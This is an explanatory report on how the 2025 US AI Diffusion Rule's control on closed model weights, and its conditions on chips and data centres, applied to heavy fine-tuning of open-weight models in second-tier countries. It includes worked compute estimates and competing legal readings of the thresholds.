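# US licences for fine-tuning open AI models with large compute in second-tier countries: scope and practicality

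## The licence requirement and the terms needed to understand it

*Biden to further limit Nvidia AI chip exports in final push* (Hawkins and Leonard, 2025), a Bloomberg report carried by Fortune, described a coming US export rule on advanced AI chips and AI models in January 2025, days before President Joe Biden left office. Most of the article was about chips, but its last paragraph covered fine-tuning, in which a company takes a freely downloadable AI model and trains it further for its own purpose. Under the rule, a company whose fine-tuning used "a significant amount of computing power" would need a US government licence to do it in a "Tier 2" country, a group that included most of the world.

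The United States never enforced this requirement. It came from the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, which was issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls. The rule took effect on 13 January 2025 and gave companies until 15 May to comply. On 13 May, the department announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by GAO, the audit office of Congress. The rule remained in the regulations until 19 November 2026, when a new BIS rule removed most of it, including the control on AI models, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster.

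### Models, weights and fine-tuning

An AI model is a program that applies a series of mathematical operations to whatever a user enters. Its behaviour depends on numbers called weights or parameters. A large model has hundreds of billions of them. Before training, the model's output is meaningless. Training feeds data through the model, measures how good the output is, and adjusts the weights a little at a time until the output improves. The Bureau of Industry and Security argued that a model's design is often public or easy to reconstruct, whereas producing the weights of an advanced model takes thousands of specialised chips running for months.

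An open-weight model is one whose developer puts the weights online for anyone to download, so anyone with suitable hardware can run, study or alter it. The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access through an app or a programming interface. US export controls have long excluded anything "published", meaning made available to the public without restriction on its further distribution, and the AI Diffusion Rule kept to that principle. It controlled only the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, a quantity that no open-weight model was known to have exceeded at the time.

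Fine-tuning complicates this division. It starts from a base model and produces a derived model with different weights, which does not inherit the base model's legal status. If a company downloads an open-weight model, trains it for three months and keeps the result on its own servers, it holds a closed-weight model. The rule could apply to that model if the additional training passed a threshold, which in simplified terms is 25 percent of the training operations. If the company published the new weights online, the rule would not cover them.

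Fine-tuning jobs vary greatly in size. In a small one, a developer trains a model on a few thousand example answers, perhaps adjusting only a small add-on set of weights, and finishes in a few GPU-hours (a GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the usual AI chip, and a GPU-hour is one of them running for an hour). In a large one, a company continues the original kind of training on hundreds of billions of words in a new language or a technical field. It may then add reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task and training strengthens whatever led to the better ones. This can take months and a large cluster. The Bureau of Industry and Security wanted to leave small jobs unrestricted, and gave the example of translation, where small firms had built many of the leading applications on open-weight models.

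### Export licences and the three country tiers

An export licence is government permission to send a controlled item to a particular recipient. According to GAO, under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 the Commerce Department keeps a list of controlled items, may require licences for them, investigates violations and enforces the rules. The detailed rules are in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover civilian goods, software and technology with possible military uses. The EAR allow some transactions under a licence exception, which is a standing permission for anyone who meets its conditions. For other transactions that need a licence, the exporter applies to Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which reviews the application under a stated policy. If the policy is a "presumption of approval", the applicant can expect a licence unless BIS finds a problem.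 If it is a "presumption of denial", the applicant can expect a refusal unless BIS finds a reason to approve.

Exports, reexports and in-country transfers can all require a licence. Exports include electronic transmissions as well as physical shipments, and in some cases the release of technology to a foreign national, according to Santa Clara University's glossary for researchers. Sending weights from a server in Virginia to a company in São Paulo is an export. If the company then sends them on to Jakarta, that is a reexport, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.14 Reexport* defines as sending an item subject to the EAR from one foreign country to another by any means. The Bureau's *§ 734.16 Transfer (in-country)* (2016) defines an in-country transfer as a change in the end use or end user of an item within the same foreign country, so the São Paulo company would make one by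 passing the weights to another firm in Brazil.

The press description of January 2025, which referred to a licence to fine-tune in a second-tier country, was a little loose. The licence requirement for weights applied to exporting, reexporting or transferring them, not to training. On the face of the definitions, a company that trained a model in Brazil and kept it there, on its own machines and for its original purpose, would not have needed a licence under that requirement. It would have needed one once it sent the model to a subsidiary abroad or handed it to a customer. A US company that trained a model at home would have needed a licence to send it to Brazil, unless an exception applied. Other parts of the rule restricted training more directly, through conditions on chips and data centres.

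The policy that applied depended on which of three tiers a country was in. The first tier was the United States and 18 allies: Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia, New Zealand, the United Kingdom, Norway and ten members of the European Union (Germany, France, Italy, Spain, the Netherlands, Belgium, Ireland, Denmark, Sweden and Finland). The third tier was Macau and the states under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Venezuela. The law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) lists them in full. Every other country was in the second tier, including Brazil, India, Indonesia, Israel, Mexico, Singapore, Switzerland, the United Arab Emirates and the other 17 members of the European Union, such as Poland and Portugal. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion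 Export* (2025) put the number of countries under chip caps at about 120, but subtracting the other two tiers from the membership of the United Nations leaves closer to 150.

The rule's test depended on both location and where a company, or its ultimate parent, had its headquarters. The regulatory text, reproduced in *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) from AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies, sets a presumption of denial for controlled weights going to any end user with headquarters outside the first tier. The Paris office of an Indian company therefore faced the same presumption as its head office in Bengaluru, while the Bengaluru office of a French company could use a licence exception if it stored the weights under specified security measures. A second-tier company would have had to apply for a licence that the agency would refuse by default.

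### Estimating how much computing a training run uses

The rule measured training in operations (FLOP), the individual multiplications and additions that a computer performs. The total number of operations in a training run is its training compute. The Bureau of Industry and Security called this total "a reasonable proxy" for a model's performance, citing research in which performance rose with the number of parameters, the amount of data and the compute. It said it would consider better measures if any appeared.

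There are two ways to estimate the total. One starts from the model and its data:

operations ≈ 6 × N × D

In the formula 6ND, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, the word fragments into which a language model's text is cut. The technical notes to the rule derive the 6 for a single simple layer. To process one token, the model multiplies each parameter by an input and adds the product to a running sum, which takes two operations per parameter, or 2N in total. Training then works backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as much arithmetic, or 4N. The total is 6N for each token, or 6ND for D tokens.

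Fine-tuning a model of 8 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens takes an estimated 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (10 × 10⁹), or 4.8 × 10²⁰, operations. This is about 1/200,000 of 10²⁶.

In practice, the formula needs two corrections. Many recent models are divided into specialised parts and use only a few of them for each token, so N should count only the active parameters. For a model with 600 billion parameters that uses 40 billion per token, N is 40 billion. Reinforcement learning raises the figure, because the model has to generate attempts before it can learn from them, and generating a token takes about 2N operations. If it generates ten tokens for every one it trains on, the total per training token is 20N + 6N = 26N operations, more than four times what the formula gives. The rule counted the operations needed for "all steps" of training and subsequent training, which appears to include generating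 those attempts.

The other method starts from the hardware:

operations ≈ chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the run achieves. It is well below 100 percent because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other; 40 percent is a reasonable estimate for a large, well-managed run. Nvidia rates the SXM version of its H100, a standard data-centre chip for AI, at about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. The run described earlier, using eight of these chips for 42 hours (151,200 seconds) at 40 percent utilisation, performs 8 × (989 × 10¹²) × 0.4 × 151,200, or about 4.8 × 10²⁰ operations.

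The hypothetical runs below use the two formulas, with the same chip and utilisation, to illustrate the range that "fine-tuning" covers.

| Active parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Hardware and time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 100 million | 4.8 × 10¹⁸ | 1 H100 for 3.4 hours |
| 70 billion | 100 billion | 4.2 × 10²² | 256 H100s for 5 days |
| 400 billion | 10 trillion | 2.4 × 10²⁵ | 10,000 H100s for 70 days |

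The largest of these is five million times the smallest. The same 10,000 chips would take about 293 days to perform 10²⁶ operations.

The methods also suit different observers. A developer knows N and D and can count exactly. A cloud company that rents out the chips knows how many the customer used and for how long, but may not know the utilisation or whether the chips were training a model or answering users' questions with a finished one. An outsider who assumes full utilisation gets an upper limit, which in the eight-chip example would be 1.2 × 10²¹ operations, two and a half times the real figure.

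### Measuring the power of a chip

Export rules on chips use a separate unit, total processing performance (TPP). It measures how fast a chip can work, whereas training compute measures how much work a run has done. The Bureau of Industry and Security defines it as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions. The formula multiplies it by 2 because each step counts as two operations. Manufacturers' data sheets count the same way, so in practice TPP is the advertised speed in trillions of operations per second times the length in bits of the numbers used. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 4,800, as does one that performs 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. If a chip handles several lengths, its TPP is the highest result. The calculation excludes the higher speeds that chips reach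 by skipping zeros in the data.

The H100's TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800, more than three times the 4,800 threshold for the strictest chip controls. The rule's quota for second-tier countries was 790 million TPP per country, which Perkins Coie equates to roughly 50,000 high-end chips. That is about 15,800 TPP per chip, which matches the H100 figure.

Multiplying by bit length makes chips comparable, but it also means that TPP does not convert directly into training compute. The definition of training operations has no such adjustment, so an operation on 8-bit numbers counts the same as one on 16-bit numbers. An H100 works about twice as fast at 8 bits, so a cluster with a given TPP can perform roughly twice as many operations in a month if its owner trains in 8-bit rather than 16-bit format. A regulator who knows only the cluster's size has to guess both the format and the utilisation.

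### What a licence requirement has to settle

A government that wants to license heavy fine-tuning can define it by a fixed number of operations, by a share of the compute used to train the base model, or by some measure of what the derived model can do. Using a share requires knowing how much compute the base model took, and a company fine-tuning someone else's model may have only the original developer's word for that. Compute is also a weaker guide to capability in fine-tuning than in training from scratch. The research that supports using it as a proxy relates a model's total training compute to its performance, and is less informative about how much a given amount of extra training improves an already capable model.

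Fine-tuning is hard to observe from outside because it happens inside data centres, and model weights are files that can be sent across a border in minutes without a customs check. Records of chip sales, cloud customers' accounts and the developer's own declarations each show part of a run. A company that trains on its own chips leaves fewer traces than one that rents them.

A government also has to be able to make someone comply, and a developer in Jakarta or São Paulo may have no office, staff or assets in the United States. To reach such developers, the Bureau of Industry and Security used a foreign direct product rule, which extends US export controls to things made abroad with specified US technology or equipment. *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) explained that the new controls applied to certain model weights produced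 abroad on advanced chips made with US technology or equipment. This gave the United States a legal claim over those weights even if a Brazilian company produced them. Whether the company would learn of the claim, or have reason to respect it, depended largely on what else it needed from American suppliers.

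## The 2025 AI Diffusion Rule: when a fine-tuned open model became a controlled item

The AI Diffusion Rule controlled model weights by adding entry 4E091 to the Commerce Control List, the list of items for which US exporters may need a licence. The one-line entry covered the parameters of any AI model trained with 10²⁶ or more operations. The notes beneath it matter more for fine-tuning. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained how to count operations in three technical notes and set out what the entry did not cover in two further notes.

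A company that had fine-tuned an open-weight model could have worked through the entry in this order:

1. Add the operations used to train the base model to those used in fine-tuning. If the total is below 10²⁶, 4E091 does not apply.
2. If the company has published the new weights, 4E091 does not apply.
3. If the total is lower than the number of operations needed to match the best published model, 4E091 does not apply.
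4. If the fine-tuning added no more than 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, or no more than 25 percent of the training operations, whichever is higher, 4E091 does not apply.

Any model still left after the fourth step was a controlled item.

### The threshold, publication and the moving floor

The first step counts the base model's training because BIS defined operations as those used for pre-training "and any subsequent training". A company that fine-tuned a very large base model could therefore reach 10²⁶ operations even if its own training used far fewer.

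BIS chose 10²⁶ because models trained with less were already stored around the world and available from foreign developers, so controlling them would have achieved little. It expected models at 10²⁶ to make activities that threaten US security much easier. The law firm Perkins Coie put the threshold at roughly double the compute of the most advanced models of January 2025, so the control covered no existing model. Another firm, Gibson Dunn, expected BIS to raise the figure over time (*BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access*, 2025).

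The exclusion for published weights is easy to apply to a model that anyone can download and pass on, but harder when a licence limits who may use the model or how they may redistribute it, because the EAR definition requires that further distribution be unrestricted. The notes to 4E091 do not address such licences. This mattered for fine-tuning because the allowance in the fourth step applied only if the base model counted as published.

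The third step sets a floor that can rise. BIS did not want to control a closed model if an equally good one was free to download, since nobody would have a reason to steal it. It defined the floor as the number of operations needed to train a model as capable as the most advanced published one, using the most efficient published methods. If, for example, that number is 1.5 × 10²⁶, a closed model trained with 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations is not controlled, but one trained with 2 × 10²⁶ is. The floor rises if a better open model appears, but BIS specified that it should not fall when better algorithms reduce the compute needed for training.

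The note did not require the best published model to be American, so a release by a Chinese laboratory would have raised the floor for everyone. In January 2025 the floor probably had no effect, because BIS knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

The floor would have been difficult to apply because the company had to estimate how much compute it would take to reproduce someone else's model, judged on "an aggregate of widely used benchmarks" that BIS did not name. It could rely on BIS guidance, or on technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy, if they had issued any. It could also ask BIS to classify the model. *The Parting Blow*, a note on the rule by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, suggested that companies ask BIS if they found self-classification difficult.

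BIS also described the floor in two ways. The explanatory preamble exempted closed models "less powerful than the most powerful open-weight model", while the note itself compares the number of operations used in training. A model trained inefficiently with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, and weaker than the best open one, would have been exempt under the preamble's description but not necessarily under the note's.

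### The allowance for fine-tuning an open model

Without the fourth step, a company that downloaded a base model trained with 9.9 × 10²⁵ operations and added only 2 × 10²⁴ of its own would have held a controlled item if it kept the result private. BIS wanted to avoid this. It wrote that users of open-weight models may need to train them further "for beneficial uses" and that a relatively small amount of training should not bring a model under the control. A company fine-tuning its own unpublished model had no such allowance, so every training operation counted towards the threshold.

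Perkins Coie read the limit as 2.5 × 10²⁵ additional operations or 25 percent of the total, whichever is higher. The total includes the fine-tuning, so a quarter of the total is a third of the base. If *B* is the compute of the base model and *E* is the extra training, then

E > 0.25 × (B + E)

0.75 × E > 0.25 × B

E > B ÷ 3

The European Union later used the same one-third share in its own test for modified models.

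The table applies this reading to four derived models, assuming that each base model is published and that the moving floor is too low to exempt the derived model.

| Base model | Fine-tuning | Total | 25 percent of total | Status if kept closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 10²⁵ | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.01 × 10²⁶ | 2.53 × 10²⁵ | Free |
| 8 × 10²⁵ | 3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 2.75 × 10²⁵ | Controlled |
| 3 × 10²⁴ | 2.6 × 10²⁵ | 2.9 × 10²⁵ | 7.25 × 10²⁴ | Free |
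| 3 × 10²⁶ | 8 × 10²⁵ | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 9.5 × 10²⁵ | Free |

The first model is not controlled, because fine-tuning is only 21 percent of its total, which is just over 10²⁶ operations. The second is over both limits, so it is a controlled item unless the company publishes it. The third is not controlled, because its total is far below 10²⁶. Its fine-tuning makes up about 90 percent of all the training and exceeds 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, but passing that figure was never enough by itself to trigger control. The fourth has the most fine-tuning but is not controlled, because its base model used so much compute that the fine-tuning share stays under the limit.

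The least fine-tuning that could have produced a controlled model was therefore just over 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, on a base model trained with 7.5 × 10²⁵. A smaller base would have needed more fine-tuning to reach 10²⁶ in total, and a larger one would have needed more to exceed a third of the base model's training compute. At the speed and utilisation used in the earlier estimates, 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations would take 10,000 H100 chips about 73 days. For a model with 70 billion parameters, that is enough to train on about 60 trillion tokens.

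### A quarter of what?

The limit is less clear in the official text than in Perkins Coie's summary. Note 1 refers to 25 percent of the training operations "defined in Note 2", but 4E091 has two notes numbered 2. Technical Note 2 defines operations as all those used in pre-training and later training, which leads to Perkins Coie's reading. The other Note 2 sets the moving floor. ArentFox Schiff read the 25 percent as a share of the operations used to train the most advanced open-weight model, which is close to the floor.

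The wording partly supports both readings. Technical Note 2 is the one that contains a definition, but elsewhere the regulatory text archived by AGORA uses "Note 2 to ECCN 4E091" to mean the note on the floor. (An ECCN, or export control classification number, identifies an entry on the list.) The same text also refers companies to the "technical notes" for self-classification instructions that are in the other set of notes, so the drafters did not keep the two sets apart.

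A better argument for ArentFox Schiff's reading is that it gives the fixed figure of 2.5 × 10²⁵ an effect, and lawyers usually prefer a reading under which every part of a provision has one. If the 25 percent is a share of the total, the fixed figure is redundant, because a quarter of any total of 10²⁶ or more is at least that much. If the 25 percent is a share of the floor, the fixed figure sets the limit until the floor passes 10²⁶, and the percentage sets it afterwards.

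A third possibility, that BIS meant 25 percent of the base model's training, has less support because BIS could have said so in Note 1. It used that measure explicitly in a separate condition for approved data centres, which limited the fine-tuning of controlled models to 25 percent of the training operations "of the original AI model".

If the floor is below 10²⁶ operations, the choice of reading makes no difference to the first three models in the table, but it can affect the fourth. Suppose the fourth model's base is the best published model and the floor equals the base's 3 × 10²⁶ operations. On ArentFox Schiff's reading, the limit is then 7.5 × 10²⁵, so a company that added 8 × 10²⁵ and kept the model closed would hold a controlled item. On Perkins Coie's reading, the company could add as much as 10²⁶ before the model became controlled.

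The preamble causes a further difficulty by giving the fixed figure as 2 × 10²⁵. The regulatory text would normally prevail, but a company relying on the preamble could have reached a different answer for the first model in the table. With a floor of 8 × 10²⁵ or less, the limit would be 2 × 10²⁵ under ArentFox Schiff's reading, and the model's fine-tuning, at 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, would exceed it. The rule was interim and open to comment and revision. Its Federal Register entry (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025) shows 67 public comments but no correction.

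Note 1 also leaves open which published model is the starting point when there are several. Suppose a company takes an open base of 8 × 10²⁵ operations, adds 2.4 × 10²⁵ and publishes the result, then adds another 2.4 × 10²⁵ and keeps that version private. The extra training exceeds the limit if it is measured from the original base (4.8 × 10²⁵ operations), but not if it is measured from the company's published version (2.4 × 10²⁵). If the published version counted as the starting point, a developer could have avoided the control by publishing an intermediate version every few months and keeping only the latest one private.

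### Which operations counted

To apply these thresholds, the company would have had to count the training operations itself. BIS included every step of pre-training and later training, on any hardware, and excluded only the collection and curation of training data. This definition is clear for most of a conventional training run but harder to apply to several common fine-tuning practices.

#### Synthetic data

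Developers often train one model on text written by another, a practice called distillation when the aim is to pass on the other model's abilities. Technical Note 3 applies when more than ten percent of a model's training operations use unpublished data from a single data-generating model. The company must then count the operations used to generate the data and, if the generating model is closed, the operations used to train that model. If several closed models each supplied more than ten percent, only the most heavily trained one counts, and no operation counts twice.

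The note is hard to apply alongside the allowance for fine-tuning. Suppose an open model trained with 6 × 10²⁵ operations is fine-tuned with another 3 × 10²⁵, half of them on unpublished text from a closed model that took 4 × 10²⁵ operations to train. The synthetic text accounts for 17 percent of the training, so the closed model's operations count and the total rises from 9 × 10²⁵ to 1.3 × 10²⁶, excluding the smaller number of operations used to generate the text. If the closed model's operations also count as "additional" training, the additional share is 54 percent and the derived model is a controlled item. If they count only towards the total, the share is 23 percent and the derived model is not controlled. The notes support either approach.

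The rule could have odd consequences for small models. Suppose a company takes an open model trained with 10²³ operations and fine-tunes it with another 2 × 10²², using unpublished text from a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶. The fine-tuning would take 256 H100s a little over two days. The text again accounts for 17 percent of the training, so the total would rise above 2 × 10²⁶. If the closed model's training counted as additional, this small model would be a controlled item. BIS can hardly have intended that, and a company that buys text through an API would rarely know how much compute was used to train the model that generated it.

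#### Reinforcement learning

A model's attempts during reinforcement learning could be classed as training, which counts, or as data collection, which does not. Technical Note 3 suggests that they count when they make up more than ten percent of the training, because it treats saved versions of the same model as a single data-generating model.

Counting the attempts can decide whether a fine-tuned model is controlled. If a model generates ten tokens for each one it trains on, as in the earlier example, fine-tuning that takes 10²⁵ operations without the attempts takes 4.3 × 10²⁵ with them. On a base of 8 × 10²⁵, the total is 9 × 10²⁵ without the attempts, which is below 10²⁶, and 1.23 × 10²⁶ with them, of which fine-tuning is 35 percent.

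#### Failed runs and merged models

A training run that a company abandons contributes nothing to the final weights, so the natural reading of a model "trained utilizing" a number of operations excludes that run's operations. It is less clear whether to count the discarded part of a run that goes wrong halfway. The developer usually returns to an earlier saved copy and continues from there, so the discarded operations were part of the same training process even though they did not shape the result.

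Developers also merge models, for example by averaging the weights of several versions fine-tuned from one base. The averaging takes almost no computing. If five teams each add 10²⁵ operations to a base of 8 × 10²⁵, each version has a total of 9 × 10²⁵ and is not controlled. If all the fine-tuning counts toward the merged model and the shared base is counted once, the total is 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations and fine-tuning accounts for 38 percent of it, enough to make the merged model a controlled item. The notes do not mention merging, and the nearest guide is the ban on double counting in Technical Note 3, which concerns synthetic data.

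#### Bases of unknown size

The company also needs to know how much compute went into the base model, which its developer may not have disclosed. Assuming a high figure is not a safe choice, because a higher estimate can move the derived model either into or out of control. If the fine-tuning takes 3 × 10²⁵ operations, then on Perkins Coie's reading the derived model is not controlled when the base took 6 × 10²⁵, because the total is below the threshold. It is controlled when the base took 8 × 10²⁵, but not when the base took 10²⁶, because the fine-tuning is then less than a third of the base. Only bases between 7 × 10²⁵ and 9 × 10²⁵ operations lead to a licence requirement, and an outside estimate of training compute could easily be off by more than the width of that range.

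### What needed a licence

Contrary to the press description, the licence requirement applied to moving the weights, not to fine-tuning them, so 4E091 would not have stopped a Brazilian company from running a controlled model at home and selling access to it abroad. BIS placed no new restriction on access through apps and programming interfaces.

When a company transferred the weights themselves, the review policy depended on the recipient, which led to strange results for companies in the second tier. BIS would have presumed denial if the Brazilian company sent its own model to its own office in Mexico or sold a copy to another Brazilian company, because either recipient would have had its headquarters outside the first tier. The company could have used the licence exception to sell a copy to a French bank, provided that the bank stored the weights in a facility that met the security conditions.

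BIS justified the presumption by citing the damage a single leak could do. A terrorist group that obtained an advanced model's weights might have permanent use of all its capabilities, and once one copy had leaked, it would be difficult to stop further copies from spreading. An attacker with the weights could also more easily remove the safeguards that make a chatbot refuse dangerous requests.

Sharing weights with staff could also require a licence, because releasing technology to a foreign national can count as an export (a "deemed export") even inside the United States. AGORA's text exempts permanent employees of companies headquartered in the first tier. An Indian company with a laboratory in California did not qualify, so it could have needed a licence before its Indian engineers there worked on the weights of a controlled model the laboratory had trained.

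The rule came closest to regulating the act of training in its guidance to cloud companies. BIS keeps a list of "red flags", circumstances that should make an exporter suspect a violation. It added one for any provider whose computing services help to train a 4E091 model for a company with headquarters outside the first tier. BIS reasoned that the customer would receive the weights after training and might then export them to a country that required a licence, in which case the provider could have aided a violation. The provider was supposed to ask whether the customer intended to export the model. If so, the provider was to apply for a licence or tell the customer to apply. If not, the guidance did not forbid the training.

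### Weights made outside the United States

US export controls normally apply to goods, software and technology that are in the United States or come from it. The weights in the Brazilian example meet neither condition, and the open-weight base was outside the EAR once its developer published it. BIS therefore needed the new foreign direct product rule to control such a model.

The rule reached models trained abroad through the chips used to train them. An earlier foreign direct product rule had extended the EAR to advanced AI chips made abroad with US technology or software, including those that most data centres use. The new one extended the EAR to 4E091 weights produced outside the United States by a "complete plant" or a "major component" of a plant, if the plant or component was subject to the EAR and in one of the listed chip and computer categories. BIS applied this language, written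 for factories, to data centres by treating chips, servers and other electronic equipment as major components. A US-designed chip made in Taiwan and installed in São Paulo was therefore enough to bring a closed model trained on it under US jurisdiction if the model met the 4E091 thresholds. The rule applied regardless of destination.

BIS also tried to stop companies from avoiding the controls by switching chips. It specified that a foreign-made 4E091 model remained a 4E091 item after further fine-tuning or quantization (shrinking a model by storing its weights with fewer digits), even if that work was done on other hardware. The provision seems less effective for a model derived from an open one, because a published base model is not a 4E091 item and has no controlled status to carry over. If a company did all the fine-tuning abroad on chips outside the listed categories, it is hard to see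 how the foreign direct product rule would have applied, even if the base had been trained on American chips.

Few companies had that option in 2025. BIS considered it impossible to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations without advanced chips and related equipment, and it had found that many foreign developers used chips made with US technology. Gibson Dunn agreed that few closed models would fall outside the rule, whose scope it called "breathtaking". But the firm thought that BIS had issued foreign direct product rules faster than it could enforce them abroad, and that it was unclear how foreign developers would learn of the new rule or whether they would comply.

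### Why publication removed the control

BIS gave two reasons for not controlling open-weight models. The first was that the best of them were less powerful than the best closed models, partly because their developers had used less compute and closed developers kept their better methods secret. NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, had also observed that companies such as Meta, Google and Microsoft released open weights, "though not always their most advanced models". The second was that BIS thought the benefits of publication outweighed the risks for the time being. Small research groups could study safety and develop defences against cyberattacks, small companies could build products that the leading developers lacked the expertise for, and governments could examine the models themselves.

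This was in line with earlier policy. *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes the Biden administration's main report on open models as advising that the government "should not restrict the wide availability of model weights", while finding it too difficult to say whether open models overall added more risk than benefit. The case for openness has changed little since. A letter on open weights published by Microsoft (2026) argued that anyone can inspect, modify and run such models on their own equipment, which makes advanced AI more accessible and adaptable.

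BIS did not separately explain why it controlled closed models made by heavily training open ones, but two reasons follow from the rest of the rule. First, if every model derived from an open one had been exempt, a company could have avoided 4E091 by starting from a downloaded model. Second, a closed model is worth stealing only if it can do something that free models cannot. Light fine-tuning adds little to what a thief could download anyway, but months of training on a large cluster may add a great deal.

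An obvious objection to exempting published weights is that a government has the least control over them. To send the second model in the table to one carefully checked customer in Mexico, the Brazilian company would have had to apply for a licence and expect a refusal, yet it would have needed no permission to put the same weights online, where anyone in Russia or North Korea could download them. A published copy could lead to every harm that BIS feared from a stolen one, including the removal of safeguards. Publication could even have released other companies' closed models from control by raising the moving floor.

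BIS could reply that publishing a model has the benefit of giving it to defenders and researchers too, whereas if a criminal group steals a closed model, most of the people who might defend against it do not have the model. Developers also had little commercial reason to publish a model merely to escape a licence. At an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations cost about $35 million, and a company that had spent that much would usually want to sell the result. The exclusion also made no practical difference at first, since no published model was known to exceed the threshold, and BIS said it would keep monitoring the risks.

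That reply works for a rule against theft and diversion, which is largely what 4E091 was, but not for one meant to keep dangerous capabilities out of certain countries. It depends on each published model's benefits exceeding its risks, and the exclusion did not involve checking this or require developers to test a model before publishing it. Evidence from the following year suggests that many did not test in ways suited to open release. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released from the start of 2025 to April 2026. Only one family met all four of the evaluation approaches they proposed, and most met none.

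*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes replacing the choice between open and closed with a series of tiers, in which a developer could release a model more widely as it showed that doing so was safe. Under this system, the Brazilian company might have been allowed to share its model with selected customers before it could post the weights online, whereas 4E091 encouraged the opposite order. But someone would have to judge each model before its release, which is technically difficult, and in the United States a government that required permission to publish would also face free-speech objections.

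## The 2025 AI Diffusion Rule: conditions on chips and data centres in second-tier countries

The control on weights would not have stopped a Brazilian company from training a large closed model and keeping it in Brazil. But the company would have needed thousands of advanced chips, and the AI Diffusion Rule also required a licence for those. BIS used its power over chips to set conditions on what some data centres could train. One of these conditions was closer than 4E091 to the licence requirement the press had described for heavy fine-tuning in second-tier countries.

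The controls covered all chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, whatever their destination. A second-tier company could buy a small number of these chips each year without a licence, apply for a licence under its country's quota, or ask BIS to approve it as a validated end user, a data-centre operator vetted in advance. Only validated end-user status came with an explicit limit on training.

### Validated end users and paragraph 7

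BIS offered two kinds of validated status. Universal status was for companies with headquarters in the first tier, such as the large US cloud providers. Companies with this status could build data centres anywhere outside the third tier if they kept at least 75 percent of their AI computing power in first-tier countries and put no more than 7 percent in any one second-tier country. US companies also had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States.

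Companies from second-tier countries could also apply for national status. It covered one country at a time and limited how many chips the company could install there. The Bureau of Industry and Security set these limits about 12 months behind the cluster sizes it expected developers to need for the most advanced models.

Both kinds of operator had to follow guidelines. Paragraph 7 of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) copy barred a validated end user from training all or part of a 4E091 model outside the first tier without BIS authorisation. It also barred the operator from renting out computing for such training to a customer headquartered outside the first tier, even if the chips were in the United States. Operators could fine-tune a 4E091 model using up to 25 percent of the operations used to train the original model.

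This test differed in several ways from the one for weights.

| | Control on weights | Paragraph 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted activity | Exporting, reexporting or transferring weights | Training |
| Who had to comply | Anyone holding a controlled model | Validated end users, their parents and subsidiaries |
| Base model covered by the fine-tuning allowance | Published | Already in 4E091, so closed |
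| Limit on fine-tuning | 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25 percent of the total (Perkins Coie's reading), whichever is higher | 25 percent of the base model's training |

For a closed base model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, paragraph 7 allowed another 5 × 10²⁵. This allowance did not apply to a published base model of the same size, because it was not a 4E091 model. The operator instead had to determine whether the derived model would fall under 4E091, which on Perkins Coie's reading required about 6.7 × 10²⁵ operations of fine-tuning. Paragraph 7 set no limit below that point, but the operator needed authorisation to exceed it.

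Suppose the Brazilian company adds 3 × 10²⁵ operations to an open base model trained with 8 × 10²⁵ and intends to keep the result closed. If it trained on its own chips, bought without validated status, it would need a licence only to transfer the weights. If it used a validated data centre in São Paulo, the operator would need permission from BIS before the training began. The guidelines gave no criteria for granting that permission.

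The 25 percent allowance was less useful to second-tier operators than it looks. Paragraph 8 of the guidelines, in AGORA's copy of the regulations, let validated end users store 4E091 weights only in first-tier countries or in facilities that first-tier companies owned or operated. An Indian company with national status therefore could not keep a controlled model in a data centre it owned and ran itself, even to fine-tune it lightly. The allowance would mainly have benefited US and allied companies that wanted to adapt their own closed models in second-tier data centres, for example to local languages. Answering users' requests with a finished model was unrestricted.

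### Certificates, records and location checks

BIS required a certificate to keep second-tier developers from avoiding paragraph 7 by renting chips from first-tier companies without validated status. First-tier buyers could receive chips without a licence, but in it they had to promise not to rent out computing for training 4E091 models to anyone located or headquartered outside the first tier, unless BIS agreed. The seller had to send the certificate to BIS only if the buyer's total reached 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s.

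Companies in second-tier countries that bought small quantities of chips signed a different certificate. They had to confirm that they were within the annual limit and would not use the chips for purposes the export rules already prohibited, such as certain military ones. The certificate did not mention training AI models.

In red flag 28, described earlier, BIS told cloud providers to ask about exports but did not prohibit the training. BIS was mainly concerned that a foreign company's US subsidiary would rent chips in the United States and send the finished weights to its parent, but it worded the red flag more broadly.

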